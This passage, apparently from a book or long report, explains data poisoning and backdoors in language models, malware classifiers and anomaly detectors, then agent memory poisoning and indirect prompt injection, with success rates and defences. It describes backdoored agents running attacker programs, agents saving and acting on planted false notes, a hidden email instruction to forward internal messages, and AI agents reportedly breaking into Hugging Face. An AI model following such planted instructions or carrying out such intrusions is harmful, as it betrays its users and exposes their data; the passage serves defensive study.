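Researchers used to express how much poisoned data a backdoor needs as a share of the training data. Hoffman cites a 2020 study of malware classifiers by Giorgio Severi and colleagues for the estimate that tampering with 1 percent of the samples might be enough. That would be 200,000 files in a collection the size of Nasr and colleagues' 20 million.

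In 2024 Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors in language models by controlling 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. Larger models normally pretrain on more text, so it is harder for an attacker to supply the same share. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of training text, 0.1 percent is 260 million tokens.

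In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

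The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while 100 documents were not enough to backdoor any of the models. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training tokens, about one six-hundredth of the share in the 2024 experiments.

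The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in two other tests. In one, the researchers resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training on selected examples that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The resulting backdoor made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

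Adding clean text gives the model no counterexamples to a trigger that never appears in that text, as with the odd string in the malware filter. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of poisoned examples by clean text.

The figure of 250 documents comes from tests of a simple, harmless behaviour in fairly small models. The researchers tested the gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining, so they don't know whether it would survive later training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier work had found harder to plant. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into the training set, rather than the number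 needed, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

### What the 2026 studies add

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would reach a training set. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead, they replaced comments in stored copies of web pages and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering software used for Dolma 3, an open training collection. They found comments on 3.4 percent of pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9 percent survived text extraction, and 5.5 percent of those also got through the filters. The chance that an attempt to comment on a randomly chosen page gets poison into the training set is therefore

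0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13 percent. To get 250 poisoned documents into the collection, an attacker would have to try somewhere between 100,000 and a million pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. They acknowledge that protection against bots may make real sites harder to reach, and that other developers' filters may work differently.

They also measured a targeted error by planting text that favoured one of two rival companies. When this text made up 0.1 percent of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred that company in 71.5 percent of comparisons, against 52.5 percent for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data nearly closed the gap, to 54.0 against 51.3 percent.

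A backdoor with a harmful effect proved more durable. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted the attack on that request as successful if any attempt ran the command.

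| Model size | Trigger that occurs naturally on the target's computer | Rare trigger that the attacker must insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

On ordinary requests, the poisoned agents performed about as well as clean ones and almost never ran the command. Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment, whereas in Graf and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning removed more of the bias from larger models. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why model size mattered differently.

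Hu and colleagues' results suggest that 250 documents would not be enough for a behaviour like this. With the rare trigger, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained on about 500,000 poisoned documents ran the command on 20.0 percent of requests, while one trained on 2,500, ten times the number in the gibberish study, ran it on 1.4 percent. Each result comes from a single training run, and an intermediate amount of poison produced a slightly lower rate than the smallest amount, so the low figures are imprecise. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

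For at least one kind of poison, an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data rather than the number of poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning data that subtly shifts a model's attitudes, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This makes sense if the effect has no rare trigger, because honest examples can then counteract it. The finding that attackers need a near-constant number of poisoned examples applies to certain backdoors, and developers shouldn't use it as a general estimate of how much poison an attacker needs.

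### Shared data, shared models and shared training

An attacker can reach many products at once by poisoning something that their developers share. VirusTotal, for example, gives antivirus companies a common collection of malware. Many developers also train their detectors on the labels that antivirus engines assign to files there. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues showed in a laboratory that an attacker can make those engines label harmless software as malicious, which poisons any classifier that learns from the labels.

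Someone may already have tried to poison VirusTotal. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, recorded the case, and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, reproduces the record and credits McAfee's threat research team. The team noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. According to the copy in PromptRiskDB, which dates the incident to 2020, many samples had arrived within a short time, their code was 74 to 98 percent similar, and all had the same compile time. The researchers found that someone had produced variants of one original file with a tool that rewrites a program's code. Some variants would not run, but antivirus products still assigned them to the ransomware family.

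This is good evidence that someone mass-produced the files, but weak evidence of an attempt to poison a model. Broken files are of little use for infecting computers, so poisoning is a reasonable suspicion. But someone testing the rewriting tool might also have uploaded its output to see which products detected it. The record has no information on who uploaded the files or why, and no measurement of harm to any detector. Hoffman says only that the upload "may have been" an attempt at poisoning.

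Downloadable models create a similar dependence. A company that can't afford to pretrain a model can download one from a public hub such as Hugging Face and fine-tune it. If the downloaded model has a backdoor, the company's product may inherit it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that later fine-tuning erased some backdoors, weakened others and left some intact, so a company can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

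Most reported problems on these hubs so far involve ordinary malicious code. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) describes hundreds of entries that steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency on Hugging Face and ClawHub, a repository of add-ons for agents. In July 2026, AI agents, which The Record reported were OpenAI's, broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they got in through a dataset that exploited flaws in the company's data-processing software, so the attack didn't require a model to be trained on the dataset. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruders had altered public models or datasets. If they had changed a popular model, everyone who then downloaded it would have received the altered version.

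In federated learning, many organisations train a model together without pooling their raw data. Each trains a local copy on its own network and sends the changes to a central server, which combines them into a global model and sends that back. Hoffman describes how an attacker who breaks into one organisation's copy could poison the global model and so expose all the others. The server can't inspect the data behind an update, because the arrangement is meant to keep that data private.

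If the server simply averages 100 updates, one very large update can outweigh the other 99. Limiting the size of each update prevents this, but a branch office with genuinely unusual traffic may also send large updates, and the global model will then learn less from it. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) reports an attack on a related arrangement, in which several parties carry out the later training of a language model. The attack introduced a backdoor during that training, and the backdoor survived a final round of safety training.

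### What the defences discard

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the finished model. This only helps if the defender can recognise the poison. Draganov and colleagues' poison survived 11 defences applied to the data, including paraphrasing every example with another model and filtering with a model that had been told exactly how the attack worked. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected a problem, but did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

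Filters remove suspicious examples before training, but they have to catch nearly all the poisoned ones. In the gibberish study, 250 poisoned documents were enough, so an attacker who expects a filter to catch 90 percent can plant 2,500. Filters also remove clean text. A filter that caught all 420,000 poisoned tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's data but wrongly rejected 1 percent of the rest would discard about 2.6 billion clean tokens, more than 6,000 for every poisoned one.

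Real filters do much worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors on poisoned fine-tuning data. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 score of 37.8 out of 100. Ordinary quality filters aren't designed to find poison. In Graf and colleagues' tests, 5.5 percent of pages with planted comments got through, compared with 7.2 percent of pages with their original comments. *TraceGuard* (2026) also points out that the defender doesn't know how much poison a collection contains, so no preset removal rate suits every collection, and that an attacker can design examples to lack whatever feature a detector looks for.

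Provenance records show where each example came from, who handled it and when it changed. They let a developer exclude untrusted sources without identifying the poisoned examples, and trace the affected models if a source later turns out to be compromised. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, treating comments separately from the main text, and comparing copies of a page over time to see what outsiders have added. These measures would also discard honest comments and recent additions.

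Accepting only trusted sources would leave language models with far less training data. Common Crawl, a general archive of the web, supplies 97 percent of the documents available for Dolma 3, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067 percent. Even a trusted source may not be safe. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. Developers of malware filters have a harder problem, because they need malicious files for training and attackers write those files.

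A company that borrows a finished model often has no access to its training data, but it can scan the model for backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a practical scanner for downloadable models. According to AI News, the method gives up formal guarantees to handle the number of models on public hubs. It needs the model's parameters, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through an API. It also can't repair the models it flags, so the main option is to discard them.

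The scanner looks for poisoned training text on the premise that a model memorises it and will reproduce it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a different backdoor. The model generated 512 pieces of text without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors are undetectable, so a scan that finds nothing can't guarantee that the model has no backdoor.

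Developers can also accept that some poisoned data will get through and limit how much any single example can affect training. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) tests several defences, including a simple one that ranks examples by how far they depart from a trusted model's predictions and drops a fixed share of the data, starting with the most unusual examples. If 1 percent of the data is poisoned and the developer drops 10 percent, at least nine out of ten discarded examples are clean.

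Halder and colleagues analysed the cost of such limits mathematically. Suppose a developer caps each example's influence at a level τ. A higher cap loses less of the information in rare honest examples, and the error from that loss shrinks in proportion to τ^(−β). But it also lets the poison do more, and the error from the poison grows in proportion to ετ^γ, where ε is again the poisoned share. If the developer chooses τ to balance the two errors, the damage to the model's performance is proportional to

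ε^(2β/(β + γ)).

When rare examples carry little information, β is large and the exponent is close to 2, so cutting the poison tenfold reduces the damage about a hundredfold. The exponent is smaller when rare examples carry more information. If β and γ are both 1, for example, the exponent is 1 and the same cut reduces the damage only tenfold.

Malware detection depends heavily on rare examples. A new family of malware first appears as a few files that look unlike anything in the training data, and a detector that limits the influence of unusual files will learn from them more slowly.

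## How learning in use lets an attacker steer a system

Slow learning weakens a malware detector because malware authors keep changing their code. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that they often submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal and revise the code until nothing detects it. So the files a detector receives a year after its release differ from its training data partly because malware authors have tested them against similar detectors.

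Retraining recovers much of the lost accuracy. In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) trained a neural network on Android apps from 2012 and tested it on apps from July 2013 to December 2018. Its average F1 score was 57.0 without updates and 89.0 with monthly updates on correctly labelled apps. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compared retraining policies in 400 experiments. Retraining only when a test detected drift gave much better accuracy than never retraining, but slightly worse accuracy than retraining on a fixed schedule.

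An attacker who supplies data to a model that learns in use can send an input, see how the model responds, and choose the next input accordingly, unlike someone who poisons a model before its release.

### A detector that follows its own average

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker can push one simple detector. The detector turns each web request into a list of numbers, which is a point in space. It keeps the average of past requests, c, and flags any request farther than a distance r from c. Because traffic changes with the time of day and with the software people use, the detector also updates its average after each request x that it accepts:

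c′ = c + (x − c)/n.

The number n is the length of the detector's memory. With n = 1,000, each accepted request moves the average a thousandth of the way towards that request. The detector does not learn from requests it flags, and the radius r stays at the value the operators set, as the 2012 journal version of the analysis specifies.

An accepted request is at most r away from c, so it moves the average by at most r/n. This limits each move but not their sum. Suppose the detector measures a single number, its average is 50 and r is 10, so it accepts values from 40 to 60. A request of 60 moves the average to 50.01, and the detector then accepts values up to 60.01. If the attacker always sends the highest value the detector will accept, 3,000 requests move the average to 80. The detector then accepts a request of 90, which is four radii from the original average.

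Kloft and Laskov proved that no other strategy moves the average faster. If the attacker supplies all the traffic, then after i requests the average has moved by

D = i/n,

measured in radii. A shift of three radii with n = 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 requests.

The result is different if the detector never forgets. Its memory then grows with every request, so each new one counts for less than the one before. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had studied this case in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov gave a new proof that the shift is at most

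D ≤ ln(1 + i/n),

where n is now the number of requests in memory when the attack begins. Solving for i gives i ≥ n(eᴰ − 1). For three radii, e³ is about 20.09, so the attacker needs at least 19,086 requests. The advantage of a growing memory depends heavily on how far the average has to move.

| Shift needed, in radii | Requests, fixed memory of 1,000 | Approximate minimum, growing memory that starts at 1,000 |
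|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 180 | 197 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 6,389 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 19,086 |

A growing memory also slows the detector's response to legitimate change. Suppose typical requests change, but so little that the detector still accepts them. With a fixed memory of 1,000 requests, the average covers 90 percent of the distance to its new position after about 2,300 requests. A growing memory that already holds 1,000 requests needs 9,000 new ones to get that far, and one that holds a million needs nine million. Kloft and Laskov point out that a detector loses the main benefit of learning in use if it keeps everything.

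They also looked for a safer way to choose which stored request to drop. Dropping the oldest request or a random one lets the attacker progress at the steady rate given by the formula above. In simulations, the attack also progressed at a steady rate when each new request replaced the most similar stored one, even though this rule preserves the variety of the memory. The attack went faster in these simulations when each request had more measurements.

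### Limits on traffic and false alarms

On a real server, most requests come from honest visitors, who pull the average back. Suppose the attacker sends a share ν of the traffic and the average is already D radii from where it started. Each request from the attacker pushes the average outward by r/n, while an honest request pulls it back by Dr/n on average. The two forces balance when

D = ν/(1 − ν).

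This is the largest shift the attacker can expect, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 10 percent of the traffic can expect to move the average by at most 0.11 radii. Moving it by three radii would take 75 percent.

The calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest requests. As the average moves, some honest requests fall outside the radius, and the detector stops learning from them, so they no longer pull it back. In the single-number example, the detector rejects a request of 50 once its average passes 60. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second limit. If the detector flags more than a share α of honest requests, the operators restore an earlier, safe state and pause the learning. The largest expected shift is then

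(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν at 10 percent and α at 0.5 percent, this comes to 0.117 radii, barely more than before.

Enforcing the second limit requires knowing which flagged requests were honest. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, perhaps for a day, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. This simple form of staged update leaves the detector a day behind its traffic. False alarms also rise when honest traffic changes, so the limit can stop the learning when the detector most needs updating.

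### The test on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on 2,950 requests recorded at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute, and on 69 attacks of 20 kinds. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. They edited the attacks to resemble legitimate requests in every respect except the malicious content, which made them harder to detect.

The attacks were just outside the detector's boundary, at typical distances of 0.058 to 0.179 radii depending on the kind of attack. The formula predicts that an attacker would need to control between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of the traffic to cover these distances. The researchers then simulated a poisoning attack for the kind that was farthest away, an exploit against Microsoft's web server software, for which the predicted share was 15.2 percent. The attack failed when the attacker controlled 14 percent of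 the traffic and succeeded with 16 percent.

The prediction was accurate, but the distances are so short that a growing memory does little to protect the system. At 0.18 radii, it raises the attacker's work only from 180 requests to about 197. In a separate test, the attacker controlled all the traffic, and the detector kept 250 requests in memory, replacing the most similar one each time a new request arrived. All 20 kinds of attack got through after at most about 88 requests, or 35 percent of the number in memory.

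The traffic limit protects busy sites more than quiet ones. Kloft and Laskov argue that generating 5 to 20 percent of the traffic on a very busy site would be too expensive for most criminals. On a server with a few hundred visitors a day, the same share might be a few dozen requests. Their analysis assumes the attacker always knows the detector's exact average, so a real attacker would probably need to generate more traffic.

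### Gradual poisoning of a network monitor

Other anomaly detectors look for relationships between many measurements. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied one that monitors a backbone network, the high-capacity network that connects smaller ones. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the traffic, and flags traffic that departs from them.

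Suppose the traffic volumes on two links normally rise and fall together. A flood on only one of them breaks the pattern, so the detector raises an alarm. But if an attacker added irregular traffic to that link while the detector was training, such surges become part of the learned pattern, and the later flood looks less unusual.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested three poisoning schemes and found that they substantially increased an attacker's chance of evading detection. They also studied a gradual version, called the "boiling frog", in which the attacker adds a little more traffic each week and the detector retrains each week on data that include the earlier additions. As with the averaging detector, each addition the detector accepts widens what it will accept next. But PCA learns both the average traffic and the directions in which it varies, so the r/n formula does not apply to it.

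Their defence replaces ordinary PCA with a version from robust statistics. Ordinary PCA measures variation by squaring each reading's distance from the average, so a few extreme readings have great influence. The robust version uses a measure of spread that a minority of extreme readings can hardly change, and it greatly reduced the effect of the poisoning. It also adjusts less to a link whose legitimate traffic has recently become erratic, so operators may get more alarms about that link until the new behaviour is common enough to change the measure.

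### Tay

Unlike the attackers in these studies, who try to avoid notice, those who targeted Microsoft's chatbot Tay had no need to. Kumar and Mehta (2017) report in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* that Tay was posting racist and sexist messages on Twitter less than 24 hours after Microsoft opened it to the public so that it could learn.

Tay is a less clear case of poisoning than its reputation suggests. Some of the worst posts reportedly came from users who told Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning, and it is unclear how much of the rest came from learning. The balance between honest and hostile users still matters for any service that learns from conversations. A new chatbot is particularly vulnerable to an organised group because it has few earlier conversations to outweigh what the group says. A limit on bad output, similar to Kloft and Laskov's limit on false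 alarms, could have stopped the learning early because the posts were obviously offensive, whereas a malware detector's errors are harder to see.

### Malware detectors that label their own training data

A malware detector needs labels for the new files it learns from, and those labels arrive late. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) explains that labeling a program requires either taking it apart by hand or running it for a long time in an isolated environment, and that neither method can keep up with the number of new files. Some detectors therefore use their own predictions as provisional labels. A detector that is, say, more than 90 percent confident that a file is harmless adds it to the training data as harmless.

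A detector that trains on its own predictions can go wrong without any attacker. Suppose a new family of malware resembles ordinary installers, and the detector classifies the first samples as harmless with 95 percent confidence. Training on those labels raises its confidence that the next samples are harmless, and it then trains on those too. Researchers call this self-poisoning, and *LFreeDA* (2025) warns that the errors can spread rapidly when drift is severe. Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues re-examined DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updated itself in this way, in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (2021). After they removed biases from the original evaluation, its performance fell quickly as "the model poisons itself".

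Alam and colleagues designed ADAPT to reduce the problem. It has separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless files, because malware changes faster and detectors become less sure about it. Each month, it moves a threshold τ towards the detector's average confidence μ for that class:

new threshold = λμ + (1 − λ)τ,

where λ sets how quickly the threshold moves. If τ is 0.9, μ is 0.7 and λ is 0.5, the new threshold is 0.8. ADAPT also trains on blends of pairs of files, with blended labels, which makes the detector's confidence a better guide to whether it is right.

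The table compares F1 scores on five collections. The first three columns of scores are for the same type of neural network. The last is for an adaptive random forest, a set of decision trees that also learned from its own labels.

| Files tested | Neural network, never updated | Neural network, own labels with ADAPT | Neural network, correct labels | Adaptive random forest, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
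| Android apps, 2020–2021 | 40.9 | 50.5 | 74.6 | 34.0 |
| Android apps, 2013–2018 | 57.0 | 76.8 | 89.0 | 61.1 |
| Windows programs, 2018 | 88.1 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 69.7 |
| Windows programs, 2020 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 97.5 |
| PDF files, 2012 | 97.4 | 97.2 | 97.6 | 29.7 |

Careful self-labelling improved the network on four of the five collections, but on the Android apps it worked much less well than correct labels did. The adaptive random forest flagged 91.8 percent of the harmless Windows programs from 2018 as malicious and missed 80 percent of the malicious PDF files.

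One likely reason is that the adaptive random forest does not keep its original, correctly labelled training data. ADAPT does, and so do two of the other self-labelling methods in the comparison, neither of which failed as badly. Like the honest visitors in Kloft and Laskov's analysis, the old files pull the model back towards what it first learned. But the methods differ in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate this cause. *MORPH* (2024) found that adding some fresh labels from people also reduced the damage from a detector's own wrong labels.

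The averaging detector's per-request limit does not apply to self-labelling, which accepts any file on which the detector is confident, however far it is from earlier files. A single retraining can also change the model's answers for many other files. These tests used ordinary malware, not files designed to corrupt the retraining, and *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* notes that existing methods of continual learning for malware do not consider robustness. These methods could therefore perform much worse under attack.

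### When analysts label the most unusual files

A company with only a few analysts can have them label the new files that least resemble the training data, then retrain on those files. The averaging detector does the opposite and learns only from requests close to its average. Choosing unusual files helps the company find new malware sooner, but it also lets an attacker get files into the training data by sending strange ones.

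*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested such an arrangement. The attacker knew a tenth of the original training files and could add only harmless files, which the company labelled correctly. The attacker put the same pattern in every planted file, then added it to malware after the company retrained. The attack succeeded only if the classifier judged the malware harmless and a separate drift detector did not include it in the 500 files it sent to the analysts.

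Against the classifier alone, poisoning helped most when the attacker could make only small changes. With the smallest changes to Windows programs, 77.7 percent of the malware got past the classifier without poisoning, and 85.5 percent did after the company had retrained with 1,000 planted files. With the largest changes, nearly all of it got past even without poisoning.

The drift detector was harder to deceive. One type, CADE, measures a file's distance from the average of each class, much as Kloft and Laskov's detector does. But it first uses a neural network to compress the file into a short list of numbers, and it retrains that network too. In several tests, planting more files made the whole attack less successful. The network has to reconstruct each file from its compressed version, so it must keep the planted files distinguishable from one another. Few of them can fit near the average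 harmless file, so the network moves files with the pattern farther out. In one configuration, increasing the planted files from 100 to 1,000 roughly doubled their average distance from the harmless centre, from 1.15 to 2.33. In others, the distance barely changed or fell.

The rule that each accepted point moves the detector further in the attacker's direction depends on the measurements staying fixed while the average moves, so it does not hold for every detector that measures distance from an average. Changing the measurements is not a dependable defence, because its effect varied with the network's size and with how the attacker prepared the files. The tests favoured the attacker in one respect, because every new file used in the retraining was planted.

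### Agents with lasting memory

Many language-model agents now learn in use without any change to the model's parameters. The agent saves notes about the user and past tasks, and a memory system later adds the relevant ones to the text the model reads. If an agent reads a malicious document and saves a false note from it, the note can influence later sessions that don't include the document. Microsoft's security researchers reported in February 2026 that people were already manipulating the memories of AI assistants for profit, to influence what the assistants recommend.

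In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) divided such an attack into three stages. The assistant has to save the false note, the memory system has to retrieve it in a later session, and the model has to act on it. They tested six models from the first half of 2026 with documents such as news articles, legal filings and code.

GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 percent of the false notes about preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2 percent. For notes meant to change an agent's actions, the figures were 91.5 and 6.5 percent. In later sessions on a related subject, a separate model that managed the memory retrieved at least 90 percent of the saved notes. GPT-5.5 then followed 54 percent of the retrieved notes about preferences and beliefs. Multiplying its rates for the three stages gives an overall success rate of about

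0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50.

Across the six models, the complete attack changed the assistant's answers in 41.0 to 73.9 percent of related conversations and an agent's actions in 3.0 to 66.0 percent of related tasks. On unrelated subjects, it succeeded at most 5 percent of the time. The researchers also took 25 attacks that had already worked and tried them on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Each assistant saved the false note in 24 of the 25 cases.

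A single false note can have so much influence because the memory system does not average its notes. In the averaging detector with n = 1,000, one request moves the average by at most a thousandth of the radius. An agent's memory may hold a thousand notes, but the model reads only the few that match the current task, and the false one may be the only note on its subject. Kloft and Laskov's limit on the attacker's share of the data therefore does not protect an agent's memory.

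A long memory still gives some protection, because the system may retrieve harmless notes instead of the false one. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one malicious instruction to something an agent read in its first session, then gave the agent further ordinary tasks. Across five memory systems, the instruction changed later behaviour at least once in 14.5 to 45.7 percent of runs. Tailoring the wording to each memory system raised the range to 30.1 to 71.0 percent.

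They also tested agents that already had a history of about 50 harmless conversations. The table shows how often each memory system returned the malicious instruction and how well it recalled the honest history.

| Memory system | Questions about the honest history answered correctly | Later tasks for which it returned the instruction | Runs in which the instruction changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
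| A-MEM | 76.9% | 38.0% | 31.5% |
| Memora | 75.0% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| Graphiti | 70.2% | 5.3% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 65.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 64.4% | 19.4% | 21.8% |

The two systems that recalled honest conversations best also returned the malicious instruction most often. This resembles the averaging detector, where settings that let it adapt quickly to honest change also help the attacker. But five systems are too few to establish a rule, and Mem0 recalled honest conversations less well than Graphiti while returning the malicious instruction more often. Graphiti's advantage seems to come from how it summarises. In one run that the researchers examined, it had stored the instruction word for word but left it out of the facts it passed to the agent.

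False notes can also multiply. An agent that follows a malicious instruction may save a record of what it did, and that record then looks like evidence that the instruction is normal practice. Among the tasks for which A-MEM returned the instruction, 63 percent involved such later copies with the tailored wording and 40 percent with the original wording. Deleting the original note would not remove these copies. This resembles self-poisoning in malware detectors, where a model's own mistakes become its training data.

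Other studies report high success rates. *MemPoison* (2026) found that poisoned memories shifted 55 to 67 percent of the answers from ten undefended agents. Notes from tools or other agents did more damage than notes from the user. But *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cautions that researchers who reported saving over 95 percent of their false notes in an earlier attack had tested it largely under idealised conditions. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured a drop in success after they added an ordinary history, which supports that caution.

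Developers can limit what an agent may save. Pulipaka and colleagues tried instructions that told the model not to save notes from outside documents. With an optimised version, Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2 percent of false notes about preferences and beliefs, down from 95.0 percent. When the attacker adapted to the defence, it saved 64.6 percent. Simpler instructions combined with markers around untrusted text worked better for some models. Under adaptive attack, four of the six models saved at most 3 percent of the false notes, but GPT-5.4 saved 26.4 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro saved 56.4 percent.

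With the optimised instructions, the models still saved what users directly asked them to remember. The markers come with a stricter rule that forbids saving anything from the marked text. An assistant that follows this rule will remember neither a false payment address from a malicious invoice nor the correct address from a genuine one.

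## Language-model agents that cannot separate data from instructions

A malicious invoice can do harm even if an agent stores nothing from it, because an agent that can send payments or e-mail may act on the text as soon as it reads it. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves text in a web page, document or message that the agent will read while working for someone else, instead of typing it to the model as in a direct injection.

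### Orders and material in one sequence

A language model receives a sequence of tokens and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next:

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

The software around the model assembles that sequence. It starts with the developer's instructions and a list of tools the model can call, such as one that searches a mailbox or makes a payment, and then adds the user's request. When the model outputs a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the sequence and lets the model continue. Suppose the developer's instructions are 2,000 tokens long, the request 30 and an invoice 1,000. The model predicts token 3,031 from all 3,030 before it, and the formula is the same for the invoice's tokens as for the rest.

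Developers use special tokens to mark who supplied each part of a language model's input, and they train the model to give the developer and the user priority over the contents of a document. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and the priority is only a learned tendency. An operating system stops an ordinary program from overwriting another program's memory, whatever the program contains. A language model has no comparable barrier, so it can follow instructions in an invoice despite the markers, much as familiar text outweighed the signs of malware in Cylance's detector.

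### The cure for SQL injection

In December 2025, David C, the technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. SQL injection is an old and well-understood attack on databases, and many security specialists took prompt injection for a new form of it.

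SQL is a language in which programs send commands to databases. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into a form, such as a surname, directly into a command. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead, the database may run it and expose or alter its records. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website sends the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the surname separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it fills the slot, so nothing a visitor types can become a command, and the programmer doesn't have to recognise malicious input.

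Developers were slow to adopt parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection. Researchers first described the attack in the 1990s, its use peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of break-ins and leaks to make it rare on websites. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software, with no equivalent of the parameterised query to end it. Filtering out suspicious text, training models to rank instructions above data, and marking the data all try to impose a distinction that the model does not make on its own. Blocking known phrases is particularly weak, because an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways.

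David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can, and work out the worst harm that could follow. If they can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

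This argument covers only what happens inside the model. The software around the model may still be able to enforce the separation, and the NCSC article recommends designs intended to do so.

### Private data, outside text and the power to act

An injected instruction does little harm by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* for its model Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives the example of an e-mail with a hidden instruction for an agent to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. The user can trigger the attack just by asking for a summary of the inbox. The attacker can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes without having to choose a victim.

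The attack works only if the agent can see private messages, reads text from outsiders and can send something out. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If the agent can't see private messages, it has nothing secret to forward. If it reads only what its user wrote, the attacker can't slip instructions into its input. If it can't send anything, the worst result may be a misleading summary.

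Willison's three conditions describe data theft, but other kinds of harm require fewer. An agent that reads invoices and can pay them may send money to a criminal without access to anything confidential, and one that can delete files may destroy them.

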